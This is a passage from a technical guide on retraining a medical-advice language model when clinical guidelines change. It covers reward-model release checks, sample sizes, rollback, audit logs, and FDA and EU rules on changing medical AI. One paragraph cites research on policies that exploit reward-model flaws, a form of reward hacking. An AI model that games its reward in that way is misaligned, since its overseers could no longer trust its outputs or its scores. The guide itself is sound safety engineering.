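If no suitable older model exists, the team can reset the reference. After the first corrected run, the policy gives the new advice 50% of the time. The team makes this policy the new reference and trains again, which raises the figure to 95%. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used periodic resets for a related reason. As training went on, the penalty began to dominate and the updates shrank, so the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

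Halving β would also reach 95% in theory. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference worked better than lowering β, even though the two methods had the same theoretical optimum. That experiment studied policies exploiting flaws in a reward model, not outdated advice. A lower β also lets every other answer change more, including those the team wants to preserve.

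Removing the penalty entirely may not be enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) studied problems that models failed to learn even though they sometimes answered them correctly. The researchers tried removing the penalty and loosening another limit on update size, and concluded that the failures also had other causes. If a model rarely gives the current advice, adding examples of it to the training groups may work better than adjusting β.

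A proof in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) illustrates a similar problem. Each training step reduces the share of forbidden outputs, then mixes in some of the reference policy's behavior. In a made-up example, each step removes 10% of the old advice, then mixes in 10% of a reference policy that gives the old advice 95% of the time. The upper bound on the share of old advice then settles at 50% instead of falling toward zero.

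### A release checklist

The team should run these checks on the reward model before using it for training, then run the relevant ones on the retrained policy. The thresholds are starting points, and the team should set its own before it sees the results.

| Check | Test | Release only if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed recommendations | At least 59 chosen at random, or all of them if there are fewer | Every one gives the result expected for that kind of change |
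| Unchanged recommendations | Control pairs, such as honey before age one | Accuracy is at most 1 point below the last release and 2 points below the original, with no new high-harm errors |
| Score scale | Typical gap between right and wrong answers on the control pairs | The gap is within 20% of the last release, or the team has rescaled the scores |
| Rephrased questions | Five wordings of each changed recommendation | At least 95% of recommendations pass in all five wordings, including every high-harm one |
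| High-harm items | Two professionals read the policy's answers | Neither finds an answer that could cause death or permanent injury |

The comparison with the original version catches losses that build up slowly. If each of five releases loses 1 point on the control pairs, each passes a comparison with the one before, but the fifth is 5 points worse than the original. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also recommends comparing a modified medical device with both its original version and its previous version.

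A change in score scale can alter training even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Suppose the typical gap on the control pairs grows from 4 points to 8. In the objective above, doubling every gap has the same effect on the best solution as halving β, so the policy can drift much further from the reference. Dividing the new scores by 2 reverses this effect. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the best solution, but it does affect a system that keeps only answers scoring above a fixed cutoff.

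The rephrased questions should come from real users where possible, because old advice can persist when a question is worded in an unfamiliar way. For example, "My son has bad eczema, is peanut butter OK yet?" may reveal outdated advice that a formal question about high-risk infants does not.

### How many test cases are enough

If a reward model is wrong on 5% of changed recommendations, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen ones without an error is 0.95^n. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the team needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

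0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The team therefore needs 59 cases with no errors. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good models. A reward model with a true error rate of 2% would pass all 59 cases only 30% of the time. A larger test can allow a few errors and still support the same claim.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Chance that a model with a 2% error rate passes |
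| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The team has to choose a row before testing. If it keeps testing the model on new sets of 59 until it passes, a model with a 5% error rate has about a 14% chance of passing within three attempts. The FDA guidance is stricter for devices. If a modification fails its test, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the modification, unless an investigation shows that the cause lay outside the change plan.

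These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, so many versions of one question still count as a single recommendation. But the team can use 59 versions of the peanut question to estimate how often the policy gives outdated advice on peanut, if it draws them at random from users' questions. If only 12 recommendations have changed, the team should test all 12. This removes sampling error across recommendations, though the team still tests only some of the ways people might ask about each one.

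### Rolling back

Sometimes the team has to undo a release. The FDA suggests that device makers consider in advance what would trigger a return to an earlier version. To return to an earlier reward model and policy, the team needs saved copies of both sets of weights, the training data, the rubrics, the guideline library and any temporary instructions. Restoring only the reward model's weights wouldn't restore the earlier advice, because the policy produces the advice users see.

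If the new policy has a fault, such as recommending honey to babies, the team can restore the previous policy. But that policy gives the outdated peanut advice, so the team would need to restore the temporary instruction too.

The response should be narrower when a court or an issuing body later suspends a guideline change, as a court did with the January 2026 vaccine schedule. Suppose a release corrected 40 recommendations and a court then suspends one of them. Restoring the old policy would fix that recommendation but make the other 39 outdated again. It's better to add an instruction for the suspended recommendation, correct the reward model, and retrain the policy in the next run. That run should not use the policy trained on the suspended advice as its reference, because the penalty for diverging from the reference would help preserve the advice.

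The team also has to check what now applies. A court order may put the earlier text back in force, but when a professional body withdraws its own advice, the previous edition doesn't automatically apply again. After the Academy's 2008 withdrawal, for example, restoring any older rubric would have been wrong.

The restored advice should get a new entry in the rubric's records, with a new start date. Deleting the suspended entry would make it impossible to judge answers from the weeks when it was in force.

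### Records for an auditor

An auditor may need to know which standard governed a particular answer. The date of the guideline isn't enough, because the policy usually catches up later. Here is an invented timeline for one change:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 3 | The new recommendation takes effect |
| March 4 | The team adds a temporary instruction |
| April 14 | The corrected reward model passes its tests |
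| June 9 | The team releases the retrained policy |
| June 23 | The team removes the instruction |

A parent who asked on March 20 got an answer from a policy that was trained on the old advice but instructed to follow the new advice. Reconstructing this requires a log of the policy version, the instruction and any retrieved text for each answer. The release record should identify the reward model used to train the policy, the guideline editions that reward model was based on, the test results and who approved the release.

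The team shouldn't announce on April 14 that its system follows the new guideline, because the policy hasn't yet been trained with the corrected reward model. The FDA similarly recommends that a device's labeling leave out modifications that aren't in the available version.

The log can also help people who received the old advice. The FDA guidance suggests that makers consider whether to rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell those patients about important differences. A service that told parents in March to wait until age three could contact them while their babies are still young enough to benefit from the correction.

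### US rules on changing medical AI

A predetermined change control plan describes specific changes that a maker expects to make to an AI-enabled device. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. The plans are optional, according to FDA webinar slides. The FDA first published its guidance on them in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025.

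A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release itself. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August version also requires checks that functions the change doesn't target have not become worse. Changes must stay within the device's intended use.

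The FDA's 2024 text calls for an explanation of how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that performance reflects the current standard of care. But a new guideline may not fit easily into a plan, because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that it can verify, and nobody can specify today what a guideline will recommend in 2028. A maker could propose a fixed procedure for adopting new editions of a guideline, but would need to ask the FDA whether that is specific enough.

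A plan permits only the changes it includes. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker of patient-monitoring software has a plan to retrain it to reduce false alarms. If the retrained software produces fewer false alarms and passes the planned tests, the maker can release the update. If the software can now also predict a patient's decline before it begins, the maker needs a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan didn't include it.

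A separate guidance determines whether some medical software counts as a device at all. The current version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, explains four criteria in US law. Software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets all four:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or certain signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, which can include clinical guidelines.
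- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool that helps pediatricians apply the peanut guideline might meet all four, but the same tool for parents would not, because the FDA says that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Not every such tool needs authorization, since the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software.

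### The European Union's rules

The EU has separate laws on medical devices and on AI, and a change to a medical AI system can fall under both. The main guidance on how they fit together is *MDCG 2025-6*, which the European Commission published in June 2025. According to RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI*, a high-risk medical AI system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the EU's check that a product meets its legal requirements. Changes that the maker planned in advance, and that the first assessment covered, don't count as substantial modifications.

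It is less clear whether such planned changes also avoid review under medical device law. RAPS reports that, under the guidance, they should not count as changes to the certified device. But Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* questions whether the AI Act's exemption extends to medical devices, because device law has no matching provision. The safer course is to apply a separate test under each law, which OpenRegulatory's explanation of the guidance, *MDCG 2025-6*, says makers still have to do.

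The AI Act's requirements for these products are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new deadline for high-risk AI built into products is August 2, 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some AI Act duties where other product law gives equivalent protection, and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* includes medical devices among the affected sectors. Medical device law already applies, though the Commission proposed changing it in December 2025.

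### Whether the rules reach a reward model

The US and EU rules apply to products, so a reward model used only in training is probably not a medical device itself. It doesn't advise patients or professionals, and correcting it doesn't change any product until the team updates the policy.

FDA rules can still affect a reward model indirectly if the policy it helps train is a regulated device. The FDA asks the maker about training data, the standard used to decide which answers are right, the triggers for retraining and the optimization methods. The maker would probably have to describe the reward model in its answers, and correcting that model could affect whether the next policy update still follows the authorized plan.

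A reward model that chooses among several answers before the user sees one is part of the running product, so replacing it changes the product directly. Adding a temporary instruction or a new guideline passage to the policy's input also changes the product directly. A maker of a regulated device therefore has to check whether its authorization covers these quick corrections before using them, and would do well to include them in its change plan from the start.
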